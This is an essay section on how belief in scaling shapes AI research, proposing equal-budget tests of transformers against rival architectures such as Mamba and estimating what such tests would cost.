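
### A comparison at equal cost

Belief in scale can lead to investment, chips, power stations and high salaries for people who know how to train large models. It can also lead to software that makes transformers run faster, and a generation of students who have studied little besides transformers. It can even create some revenue, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once Anthropic's investors, suppliers and customers. But it can't set the exponent of a scaling law or make a business keep paying for a model that doesn't help.

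Belief in scale also affects the choice of methods indirectly. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, held for decades partly because the whole industry planned around it. That shared expectation set the pace, but the industry could keep to it only because physics allowed smaller transistors. Scaling may be similar, in that money attracts able researchers who find better methods, and size gets the credit for the improvement.

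A fair test of the criticism would give a rival method the same total budget as the transformer, including software, data and the search for good settings. Lourie and colleagues needed 256 combinations of settings at each size to get an accurate scaling law, so a neglected method that has had only four tries hasn't really been tested. Researchers would train both kinds of model over at least a thousandfold range of compute and register a forecast before the largest runs. They would then report the loss against both arithmetic operations and dollars.

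If the transformer did better both per operation and per dollar, and its lead grew with compute, Hooker's and Hao's suspicion would be much weaker. If the rival did better per operation but worse per dollar, the transformer would owe its position to the hardware. The most expensive discovery would be that the rival's loss fell more steeply, because companies would have scaled up the wrong architecture. To test the claims of Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker, researchers would instead give two teams the same budget, including several years of running costs, to solve a problem for a hospital or a school. One team would use a small specialized model and the other a large general one.

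Nvidia researchers have run something close to the first test. In "An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models" (2024), Waleffe and colleagues trained models with 8 billion parameters on the same 3.5 trillion tokens. One was a transformer and another used Mamba, a design that carries forward a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token. The pure Mamba model did well on many tasks but lagged on those that required copying from the text. A hybrid of the two designs beat the transformer by 2.65 points on average over 12 standard tasks. So a company that sells chips for transformers did test at least one alternative, and found it useful in combination with the transformer rather than as a replacement. But Mamba's inventors had designed it to run well on existing chips, so the result provides little evidence about methods that don't.

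More such tests would be cheap. At DeepSeek's reported cost per operation, a run of 10²³ operations costs about $160,000. A series of runs from 10²⁰ up to that size, plus ten times as much for tuning, would cost less than $2 million, though a less experienced team would pay several times more. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $2 million on compute about every half hour. The largest commercial runs would still be at least a hundred times larger than these tests, and a method that needs new chips would cost far more to try.
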